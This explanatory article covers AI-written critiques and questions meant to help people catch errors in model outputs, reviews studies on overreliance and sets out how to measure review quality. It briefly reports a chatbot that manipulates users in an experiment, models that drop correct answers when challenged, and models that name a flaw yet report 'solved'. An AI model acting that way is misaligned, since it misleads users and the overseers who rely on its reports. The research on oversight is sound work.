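# AI critiques and AI questions as prompts to review model outputs

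## What AI critiques and AI questions are

AI critiques and AI questions are short texts that an AI system shows beside an answer so that the user checks the answer before using it. A critique points out a specific flaw, risk or limit in the answer. A question asks the user to reason about the answer and leaves the judgment to them. Both are meant to address a common problem: people often accept wrong answers from chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools that they could have caught. Researchers have tried critiques and questions on summaries, code, factual claims and plans, and Microsoft suggests both to teams that build AI products.

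Suppose a user asks a chatbot where to put some savings, and the chatbot replies that "technology stocks provide the highest returns on investment". The example comes from *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's review of about 50 papers, which Microsoft published in March 2024. The review proposes that the system show a question beside the reply: "In what situations might technology stocks not offer the highest returns on investment?" It gives no critique of this claim, but an invented one might read: "This claim names no time period. Between 2000 and 2002, technology stocks lost far more than the market as a whole."

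The critique gives the user a reason for doubt and something to look up. With the question, the user has to find the reason, which might be the crash after 2000, high share prices today, or the user's need for the money next year. The chatbot's claim is the answer under review, which the user must accept, correct or reject. The critic is the model that comments on that answer, and it may be the same model that wrote it. A critic can also give a verdict, an explicit judgment that the answer is right or wrong, such as "This claim is false." The losses after 2000 are only evidence, although a user who reads a list of flaws can usually guess the verdict.

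### Why people accept wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. A user who rejects every output never overrelies, so a fall in overreliance doesn't by itself show that people have become better judges. Showing that requires both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a person or critic flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that they flag as wrong. If critiques raise both rates equally, users have become warier but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

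One reason for overreliance is that checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice in which people weigh that effort against the benefits. In five studies with 731 participants in all, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice reduced overreliance on hard mazes, which took real work to solve alone, but not on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for a correct answer. People skipped the check when it took about as much effort as doing the task themselves. Mazes are a favorable case because anyone can trace a route with a finger, which is easier than checking a claim about investment returns.

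Another reason is that, according to Passi and colleagues, users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an AI's output as signs of its accuracy. Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023) describe the likely mechanism in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*. Text that is easy to take in raises readers' confidence, and confident readers spend less time thinking and change their minds less often. They mostly extrapolated this from general psychology and called for tests on AI output. Later experiments have found stronger support for some of the three cues than for others.

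In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 people rated short academic summaries from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some of the summaries were polished but fabricated, including one about a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. With no label or other aid, participants gave the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". However, topic may have affected the ratings, because in the unaided condition the true text was always about quantum computing and the false text about silk or matcha.

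The evidence on length is less clear. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make them more accurate. But *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues, 2026) found that short answers did not help people catch errors. In that study, 24 professionals judged 15 model answers to reasoning problems, seven of which contained planted errors. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. With so few participants, the margins are wide and the advantage of medium-length answers may not hold up, but the low detection rate at every length is a more reliable result.

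The claim about speed has the weakest support. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, delayed a chatbot's replies to 240 people by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, and many participants took a delay as a sign of deliberation. This result suggests the opposite of the claim but does not refute it, because participants did not rate accuracy.

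### Cognitive forcing functions

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to interrupt routine acceptance and make the user think before going on. AI researchers took the idea from medicine, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that require a doctor to explicitly exclude an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps also work on AI advice. For each photographed meal, their 199 participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

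Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation that gave the expected carbohydrate reduction and flavor match. One version of the explanation also included a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs delayed the same suggestion. In one, participants had to click a button to see it. In another, they made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The results below pool the three designs because they did not differ significantly from one another.

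| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI at all. Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no significant gain. Because a quarter of the scored questions carried wrong advice, we can calculate that accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with immediate explanations and about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing less reliance on both wrong and right suggestions, so at least part of the effect was general wariness. When the measure was the full decision, which included the best replacement,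 overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, though the average ratings show a weaker pattern. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and preference were not significant. The dislike shows up in correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they trusted and preferred least. The dislike was clearest among participants with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying mental effort, who preferred the forcing designs less but gained more from them. Their rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall among the other participants, from 50% to 37%, was not significant.

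None of the three designs contained a critique or a question. They relied on a delay, the order of steps and a button, so it is not obvious that the result carries over to text that a user can ignore. Later evidence is mixed even for forcing functions themselves. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with a sample of 373, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that at times tried to manipulate them. Without protection, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The figure was 53.7% when a second AI warned them at the moment of manipulation, and 63.0% when they were also required to write a response. The 63.0% rate did not differ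 significantly from either of the other two.

### How Microsoft's guidance pairs the two

Passi and colleagues first list critiques among "verification-focused explanations", which help a user judge whether an output is correct rather than explain how the model arrived at it. These critiques supply evidence, descriptions or solutions for specific flaws. Later, they list a model's critiques of its own output, along with questions, among cognitive forcing functions. They say that a verification-focused explanation describes why an output is wrong, while a question helps users reason about why it *may* be wrong.

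Critiques are listed as both explanations and forcing functions, but these have conflicting aims. An explanation should make checking easier, while a forcing function should make users spend effort they would otherwise have saved. One critique could do both by catching the user's attention and then shortening the search for errors. But users can ignore a critique in a side panel more easily than a 30-second wait, and those who read it may accept it as casually as the answer.

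Microsoft's later guidance treats AI critiques and AI questions only as cognitive forcing functions. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) sets three goals for designers: give users a realistic picture of what the system can do, signal when they should verify, and make verification easier. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (2025) turns these goals into a table for product teams. It lists "AI critiques, AI questioning" under the signaling goal, alongside confirmation dialogues and time to think, and puts sources and explanations under easier verification. Critiques and questions must therefore meet a demanding standard, because a signal to verify is useful only if it appears more often, or more strongly, beside wrong answers than beside right ones.

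Microsoft also shows an example of each in its HAX Toolkit, a set of tools for planning AI products. In Microsoft's *AI Critiques* (2025), a model has sorted 18 words alphabetically and put "evolve" before "estimate". The critique gives the two words and their correct order. In *AI-framed questioning*, the example is an argument that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The system asks whether the failure of one bill in Britain means that other government actions would fail too. This question contains no verdict, but it is much more leading than the one about technology stocks because it nearly names the fallacy.

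Both examples come with the warning that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with their system's actual users. Passi and colleagues describe three ways these measures can backfire. Explanations can increase overreliance, because users find them convincing even when they contain contradictions and fabrications. Critiques can push users toward underreliance, because seeing more mistakes lowers their opinion of the whole output. Questions add mental work for people who don't have time to reflect or don't want to.

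### Reasons for hope and a reason for doubt

The case for critiques assumes that confirming a flaw takes less work than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) start from this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and illustrate it with bugs in code. In the alphabetizing example, the critique lets the user compare one pair of neighboring words instead of comparing 17 pairs and checking that no word is missing. The critique of the technology stocks answer saves less work, because the user still has to look up what happened after 2000 or trust the critic. Critiques save no work on flaws that the critic has missed.

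Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from five kinds of exam. In the first stage, participants answered the questions. In the second, they read two earlier answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. In the third, they read the answers and two such critiques, then decided again. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, while each stage took roughly 15 minutes per question. Accuracy also rose at each stage in the other four exams, usually in less time.

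Some of that gain comes from having more people's work to read. When Wen and colleagues held total effort constant by letting several people vote, a vote among independent answers reached 82% in mathematics, and in Chinese reading a vote among critiques did as well as the next stage. The benefit was also less consistent when a language model wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics problems, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading answers from the larger of two models, 70% after also reading its critiques, and 66% after one further layer of critiques. On an English test with the smaller model, critiques helped more, raising people's scores from 59% to 67%. These results still support the assumption, but the advantage varies greatly with the task and the critic.

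A question leaves the work of checking with the user, so the argument for questions does not depend on making checking easier. The hope is that someone who has to think of a counterexample, with no verdict to defer to, will engage with the claim. Passi and colleagues base this on a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which AI-written questions helped people spot faulty logic. The cost-benefit account of checking gives some reason for caution, since people will be tempted to skip a step that adds effort. Also, if the system asks questions only beside doubtful answers, users can treat the question itself as a verdict. If it asks them beside every answer, the presence of a question doesn't help users tell which answers are doubtful.

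The main worry about both methods is that users may believe the critic without checking what it says. A user who drops the claim about technology stocks because a critic objected may have checked nothing, and would have dropped a true claim just as readily. People are not good at noticing when this sort of help has misled them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that people who checked claims with AI explanations or retrieved passages were overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Critics can also raise needless doubts. Passi and colleagues note that language models often abandon correct answers when challenged, and give the example of a model that locates the Taj Mahal correctly, then says it is in Australia after the user asks "Are you sure?" A request for self-critique is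 a similar challenge, and it could produce objections to correct answers.

The manipulation experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggests what deference to a critic might look like. The warnings changed what people did, but 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings reported no greater awareness of manipulation than those who did not. The warned participants may have become more cautious in general or simply followed the second AI. The compliance figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover only recommendations that people had reason to resist.

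## How to measure whether a prompt improves review

Researchers have to count how often users reject correct answers as well as how many errors they catch. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a critique or question made users better reviewers or only more suspicious.

### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a user reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Without a prompt, the user rejects 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. With a prompt, these rates rise to 60% and 25%.

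| Outcome | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer rejected (hit) | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answer accepted (overreliance) | 60 | 40 |
| Right answer accepted | 810 | 675 |
| Right answer rejected (false alarm, or underreliance) | 90 | 225 |

The user catches 20 more errors but also rejects 135 more correct answers. Published experiments don't always report both halves of this table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured how people rely on AI advice. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, although some of the others used different measures that also cover correct advice.

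The most common measure in that review was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which 16 of the papers used. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake, but it depends heavily on how many of the answers are wrong. In the table, the share of correct judgments falls from 85% to 73.5%. If half of the answers had been wrong and the rejection rates had stayed the same, the share would have risen from 65% to 67.5%.

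Accuracy can also rise for opposite reasons. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine an AI that gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right 70% of the time. A person who can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and follows half of them, makes the correct decision 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise this to 60%. With one, the person follows only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right. They catch every error but override 40 of every 70 right recommendations. With the other, the person follows 90% and overrides only right ones, so they catch no errors, and their accuracy rises because they defer more often to an AI that is usually right.

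### Telling judgment from wariness

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It describes how people pick out a signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for faulty AI outputs. In this model, each answer leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer rejects any answer that passes a certain threshold. A prompt can lower the threshold, which raises hits and false alarms together. Or it can move the two ranges apart, which means that the reviewer sees the difference more clearly. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the averages of the two ranges:

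d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

For the user in the table, d′ is −0.253 − (−1.282), or 1.03, without the prompt and 0.253 − (−0.674), or 0.93, with it. If the user had only lowered their threshold for rejecting answers until they caught 60% of the errors, they would have rejected about 22% of the right answers. They actually rejected 25%, so with the prompt they caught more errors but were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

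In a real experiment, a difference this small would mean little. If each group made 200 judgments of wrong answers and 200 of right ones, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2, twice the difference. Researchers could conclude only that they found no sign of better discrimination. Rates of 0% and 100% cause another problem, because they make z infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong answers, and to treat false alarms in the same way. A user who catches eight errors out of eight then has a hit rate of 94%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can spot AI teammates.

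*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports both d′ and c, the position of the threshold, which equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. In the example, c drops from 0.77 to 0.21, so the user leans less toward accepting. This shift is most of the prompt's effect. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, while here a hit is rejecting a wrong answer. This difference reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

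Researchers can also look for better discrimination without calculating d′. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests whether explanations change how often people follow advice by different amounts when the advice is correct and when it is incorrect. If the amounts are about the same, a higher overall score for appropriate reliance is not evidence that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

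### What the user thought first

A user who accepts a right answer may have checked it, or may have held the same view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, try to separate these cases by asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's advice, and for a final decision afterwards. They count only the cases in which the person's first decision and the advice disagree, and they calculate two shares:

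- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own decision.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and these scores are reversed for someone who never follows it. Passi and colleagues, in their review for Microsoft, define correct AI reliance more loosely, so that agreeing with right advice counts even if the user already had the right answer. This brings back the ambiguity that Schemmer and colleagues wanted to remove.

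The two shares work well for critics if users judge each answer both before and after reading the critique. The critic's objection then counts as the advice. A user who first accepts a wrong answer and then rejects it after a sound objection shows correct reliance on the critic. A user who accepts a right answer and keeps to it despite a mistaken objection shows correct self-reliance. If users have only shifted their trust from the answering model to the critic, correct reliance on the critic will be high and correct self-reliance low.

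One drawback of this method is that when the AI's answer is the advice, as in the original measure, it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake as the AI and then corrected it. Helping them correct it may be the most useful thing a critique can do. Schoeffer and colleagues also object that in real work people often make no independent decision before they see the AI's output, and that they may cling to a first decision once they have made it. Asking for a first decision can also change the behavior being measured. It was one of the three cognitive forcing functions in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, so a control group that has to judge every answer first already receives a mild intervention against overreliance. Even so, 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps.

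### Sensible decisions with bad results

All of these measures grade users by whether the answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it makes the grade depend on luck. They imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. Following the AI was then "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart.

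They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is a good decision even when the AI is wrong. Similarly, it is sensible to accept an answer because a critic with an excellent record found no fault in it, even if the answer contains an error.

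What a user can expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld mention the AI's past performance, the details of the case, the recommendation itself and any explanation. A user who goes only by past performance will always choose the AI's answer or always choose their own, depending on which has the better record, so they can never do better than that one alone. Strategy-graded reliance is harder to score because researchers have to establish what each user had reason to expect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a partial solution. It compares people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's own first prediction with the AI's, and with the results of using either prediction alone.

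Outcome grading is still good enough for comparing groups, because luck evens out over hundreds of answers if both groups review the same ones. The objection matters more for judging individual decisions and for deciding whether following a critic is a mistake.

### When trust moves to the critic

A critic can make users worse at catching errors even if every critique it writes is correct. Suppose that it flags a share h of the wrong answers. Users catch a share c_f of the errors it flags and a share c_u of the errors it doesn't flag. In total they catch:

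h·c_f + (1 − h)·c_u

In an invented example, users catch 40% of errors without help. With the critic, they catch 80% of the errors it flags but only 10% of the others, because they check less carefully when it raises no objection. If the critic flags a fraction h of the errors, users catch 0.1 + 0.7h of all errors, so the critic helps only if it flags more than 43% of them. If it flags 30%, users catch 31% of all errors, fewer than they caught alone. They would have caught 52% if they had kept checking the unflagged answers as carefully as before. An experiment that included only answers with critiques would miss this loss and show a rise from 40% to 80%.

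However, users may catch few unflagged errors because the critic flagged the obvious ones and left the difficult ones, not because they relaxed. If people working alone would catch 40% of all errors and 70% of those this critic flags, they would catch only 27% of the rest. A fair test therefore compares users with and without the critic on the same unflagged errors.

False alarms are a separate problem. If 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong and a critic flags 70% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, it flags 70 wrong answers and 135 right ones. Only about a third of its flags point to a real error, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

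Users may start to ignore a critic that raises many false flags. Designers of safety alarms call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that these designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and that the frequent false alarms can make operators slower and less willing to respond. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. Even so, a critic's designer can't assume that users will keep catching 80% of flagged errors when two flags in three are mistaken.

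Other users may follow every flag, which can raise their d′ without improving their judgment. A critic with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 15% has a d′ of 1.56. A user who rejects exactly what it flags has the same d′ without reading any answers, compared with 1.03 for the unaided user in the earlier example. The decisions have improved, and on Fok and Weld's view deferring might even be sensible, but the user contributes nothing and will repeat all of the critic's mistakes.

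The flagged answers show whether users are checking the objections. Users who check them should reject a larger share of the 70 flagged wrong answers than of the 135 flagged right ones. Users who reject 80% of both groups catch 56 errors but throw out 108 right answers, and show no sign of having judged the critiques.

### Answers that are partly right

This section has so far assumed that each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, which suits multiple-choice questions better than summaries, code or plans. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measures fail for language models for this reason, among others. A user may accept most of a draft, drop one claim and ask for a revision of the rest. A long conversation may have no single moment when the user accepts the output, and advice about a career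 or a relationship may have no agreed right answer.

They suggest measuring how far the user's final text differs from the model's, tracking how much users adopt from one turn to the next, and planting errors to see whether people rely more on correct outputs than on incorrect ones. For example, researchers could plant three false sentences in a summary and count how many the user removes. They would also need to count the true sentences the user removes, because someone who deletes sentences indiscriminately could remove the false ones too.

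For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring whether users achieved what they wanted. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the desired result. Fok and Weld's objection about luck applies to this definition, since good advice can turn out badly. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions, which avoids the objection. Someone who relies heavily on a model and rarely checks anything may be overrelying even if the answers so far have been correct.

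People can also spot an error without being able to fix it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI's answer is right and who solve the problem themselves when it isn't. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI they end up with 82% and 55% correct answers. If users are supposed to correct an answer, a study should therefore score the corrected version as well as the decision to reject.

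### What a good study needs

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 papers used novices as participants and that seven used a simulated AI, which limits how far the results apply to experts at work. Whoever takes part, a study of critiques or questions should include the following:

- Right and wrong answers, with separate results for each. Schemmer and colleagues showed every participant 16 hotel reviews and chose them so that the AI was wrong about half, although its normal accuracy was 86%. This provides enough cases of both kinds, but people who meet so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use.
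- Right and wrong critiques. Some should object to answers that are right. Others should object to wrong answers for a bad reason, because a user who rejects such an answer may have followed the critic without checking.
- Silence from the critic, on wrong answers as well as right ones. A system that asks questions about only some answers needs the same test, since users may take the absence of a question as approval.
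- A control group that reviews the same answers without any prompt. Another group could see a bare flag in place of the critique, which would show whether the text adds anything to the verdict.
- Time taken. If users with a prompt spend two minutes on each answer and the control group spends one, the extra minute may explain the whole improvement. Asking some of the control group to spend two minutes as well would test this.

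## AI critiques of summaries

Research on AI critiques as an aid to reviewers largely began with an experiment that OpenAI published in June 2022. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to criticize summaries. People who saw its critiques found more flaws, including more of those that other people had planted. It is less clear whether the critiques made them better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

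### How the critic learned to criticize

Each summary covered one aspect of a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page. In one training example, the task was to describe a story's setting. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

OpenAI's paid labelers produced the training data in three rounds. They first wrote topics and summaries, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The labelers then reviewed that model's summaries, listed each flaw and rated its severity from minor to critical. In the last round, they judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. The training set for these summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness.

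A single model learned to write summaries, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, write critiques, and estimate the probability that a labeler would find a critique helpful. In the experiment, it was therefore often critiquing its own summaries.

The critic also had no way to approve a summary. Its prompt asked whether there were any critiques of the answer, and the researchers filled in "Yes" before the model wrote anything. It produced objections even to good summaries. One summary used a complete sentence to list three ways to accompany Bach's motets. The critic suggested that it "could be phrased as a complete sentence", but gave this critique only a 4% chance of being helpful.

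### What the labelers found

For each topic, six labelers who had not seen the text reviewed three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person had hidden a flaw that was hard to detect. Each summary had two reviewers, one with critiques and one without. The labelers were told to list as many flaws as they could, with no time limit, and to rate the summary from 1 to 7.

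Labelers who received help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's helpfulness score. They could adopt one with a click and then edit it.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
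| Model's summaries: labeler listed at least one flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The planted flaws are the strongest evidence, because the researchers knew about them in advance. In one misleading summary, the writer had changed one detail, making Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs responsible for preventing offenses by "judges" instead of by the police service. The labeler without help listed two omissions but missed the change, while the labeler with help adopted a critique that pointed it out.

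Both detection rates have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. With help, they listed about 50% more flaws than without, and they adopted about as many from the model as unaided labelers found. This implies that labelers with help wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as unaided labelers did. They may have had less left to write because the model had already covered the obvious flaws, or they may have searched less. The published averages don't show which, because they don't separate planted flaws that the model mentioned from those it missed. The researchers released the critiques that each labeler saw, so others could make this comparison.

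Labelers did not take longer when they were shown critiques. In an earlier trial, they spent about six minutes on a summary whether they saw zero, four or eight critiques, but they listed an average of 0.74, 1.06 and 1.31 flaws, respectively.

### Whether the extra criticism was sound

A labeler who sees eight AI critiques of a summary might accept some bad ones, and a longer list of flaws would not rule this out. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the critiques of them. These writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had seen AI critiques and 73% when they had not, so labelers had not simply started to accept anything the AI wrote.

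However, the lists of critiques grew longer while the share of invalid ones stayed stable, which works out to a rise from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid critiques per summary. The check covered only summaries with a planted flaw, so it gives no false alarm rate for sound summaries. The writers came from the same pool of labelers whose critiques had trained the model, so their standard for what counts as a flaw may have matched the model's.

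When labelers had AI critiques to help them, the largest increases in the flaws they reported were in minor flaws and in complaints that a summary had left something out, which is true of almost any summary. For example, one honest summary said that the narrator was looking for a coworker "at the court". A labeler without help rated it 7 out of 7, while a labeler with help rated it 5 after adopting a critique pointing out that the two worked at a golf course. The critique is correct, but the error would hardly have misled a reader who wanted to know what happened to the coworker, who had died.

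The average rating dropped from 5.6 to 4.9, so labelers became more critical, but they may or may not have become more accurate. Individual ratings were also noisy. For example, one labeler recorded a "critical" error in a misleading summary and still gave it 7 out of 7.

The researchers had first tried a more direct test. They asked people to compare answers and counted a choice as correct if it matched the view of five unaided reviewers. Critiques written by humans improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been chance. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), does not mention this result. A similarly titled Alignment Forum post by someone who used to work with the team, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, explains that a clear answer would have taken a huge amount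 of human time. The post calls the planted flaws the cleanest evidence and the study a promising sign, though "not yet a convincing demonstration".

### From labelers to ordinary users

The labelers' job was to find flaws, and each critique they adopted got them closer to finishing it. Someone who wants to use a summary has the opposite incentive, since every flaw means more work. Such a user might ignore the critiques, which would then help less than they helped the labelers. But most users aren't looking for flaws, so a good critique might also help them more. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger. No one in it had to decide whether to accept or reject a summary, so it did not measure overreliance or underreliance directly.

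In a product, a critic that always objects would do little to help users tell good summaries from bad ones, because its critiques would appear beside both. The helpfulness scores could filter out the weakest objections, but the study did not test how labelers would do with only the high-scoring ones.

The task was also easy. According to OpenAI, people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, and they have the source text in front of them. A critic has more room to help on harder tasks, but its critiques are also harder to check. Saunders and colleagues suggested moving to tasks with more objective answers, such as coding. OpenAI later moved to coding with CriticGPT, described in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

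### Telling that a summary is bad and saying why

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their model might rate a summary as probably flawed but be unable to generate a critique that explained the flaw to the user. Similarly, most people can distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a dog but would struggle to explain why the cat isn't a dog.

A probability is hard to compare with a written critique, so the researchers used both to do the same job. The model wrote two summaries on the same topic, and they chose between them in three ways:

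- Generation: take one at random.
- Discrimination: take the one that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- Critiquing: have the model write a critique of each, ask a person whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and take the summary with the less serious flaw.

People then judged the quality of the chosen summaries. One measure was how often a chosen summary beat a random one from the same model. Choosing at random scores 50%. Always choosing the better of two summaries scores 75%, because half the time the random summary is the same one, and that tie counts as half a win. The "discriminator-critique gap" is the quality of the summaries chosen by discrimination minus the quality of those chosen by critiquing.

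For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same size as models became more capable, even though a person helped with critiquing by throwing out invalid objections. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it. In a separate test, the model had to pick an honest summary over a misleading one. It chose better using its estimate of whether each summary was flawed than using its helpfulness scores for critiques, however many critiques it wrote.

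The researchers concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate". They note that a model could have such knowledge without having found a specific error. For example, it might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries often contain flaws, so it would be right to be suspicious but have no flaw to report. The gap also depended on the task. It was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. On those tasks an automatic checker replaced the person, so the model could try critiques it had little confidence in and let the checker reject the bad ones.

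### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Recent studies use different tasks and methods, so they don't directly show whether the gap for summaries has closed. They do suggest that newer models can usually explain a specific flaw after flagging an output as flawed.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems made impossible by changing one value or assumption, along with 30 valid versions. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". One model refused many problems only because they were hard to compute by hand. The other 13 rejected problems 279 times, and 275 of those replies named the planted flaw.

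In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the sounder of two nearly identical research proposals, one of which contained a planted flaw. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Many models got some pairs right in only one order, which suggests guessing. In these cases, however, the more capable models' explanations named the planted flaw over 86% of the time, according to another AI model that assessed them.

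Both studies used planted flaws that fit into a sentence. Vague or badly balanced summaries may be harder to criticize, and a gap would be most likely to remain for those.

In the engineering study, three recent models also gave verdicts that did not match their reasons. They failed to reject 12 impossible problems, and all 12 replies stated the flaw but still reported "solved", usually after answering a corrected version of the problem. This reverses the 2022 gap, because the models gave the criticism without the verdict. A user who looked only at the status would miss the flaw. Eight of the 12 cases involved the same kind of beam, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in AI graders of mathematical proofs, which sometimes identified a fatal error but still gave generous partial credit.

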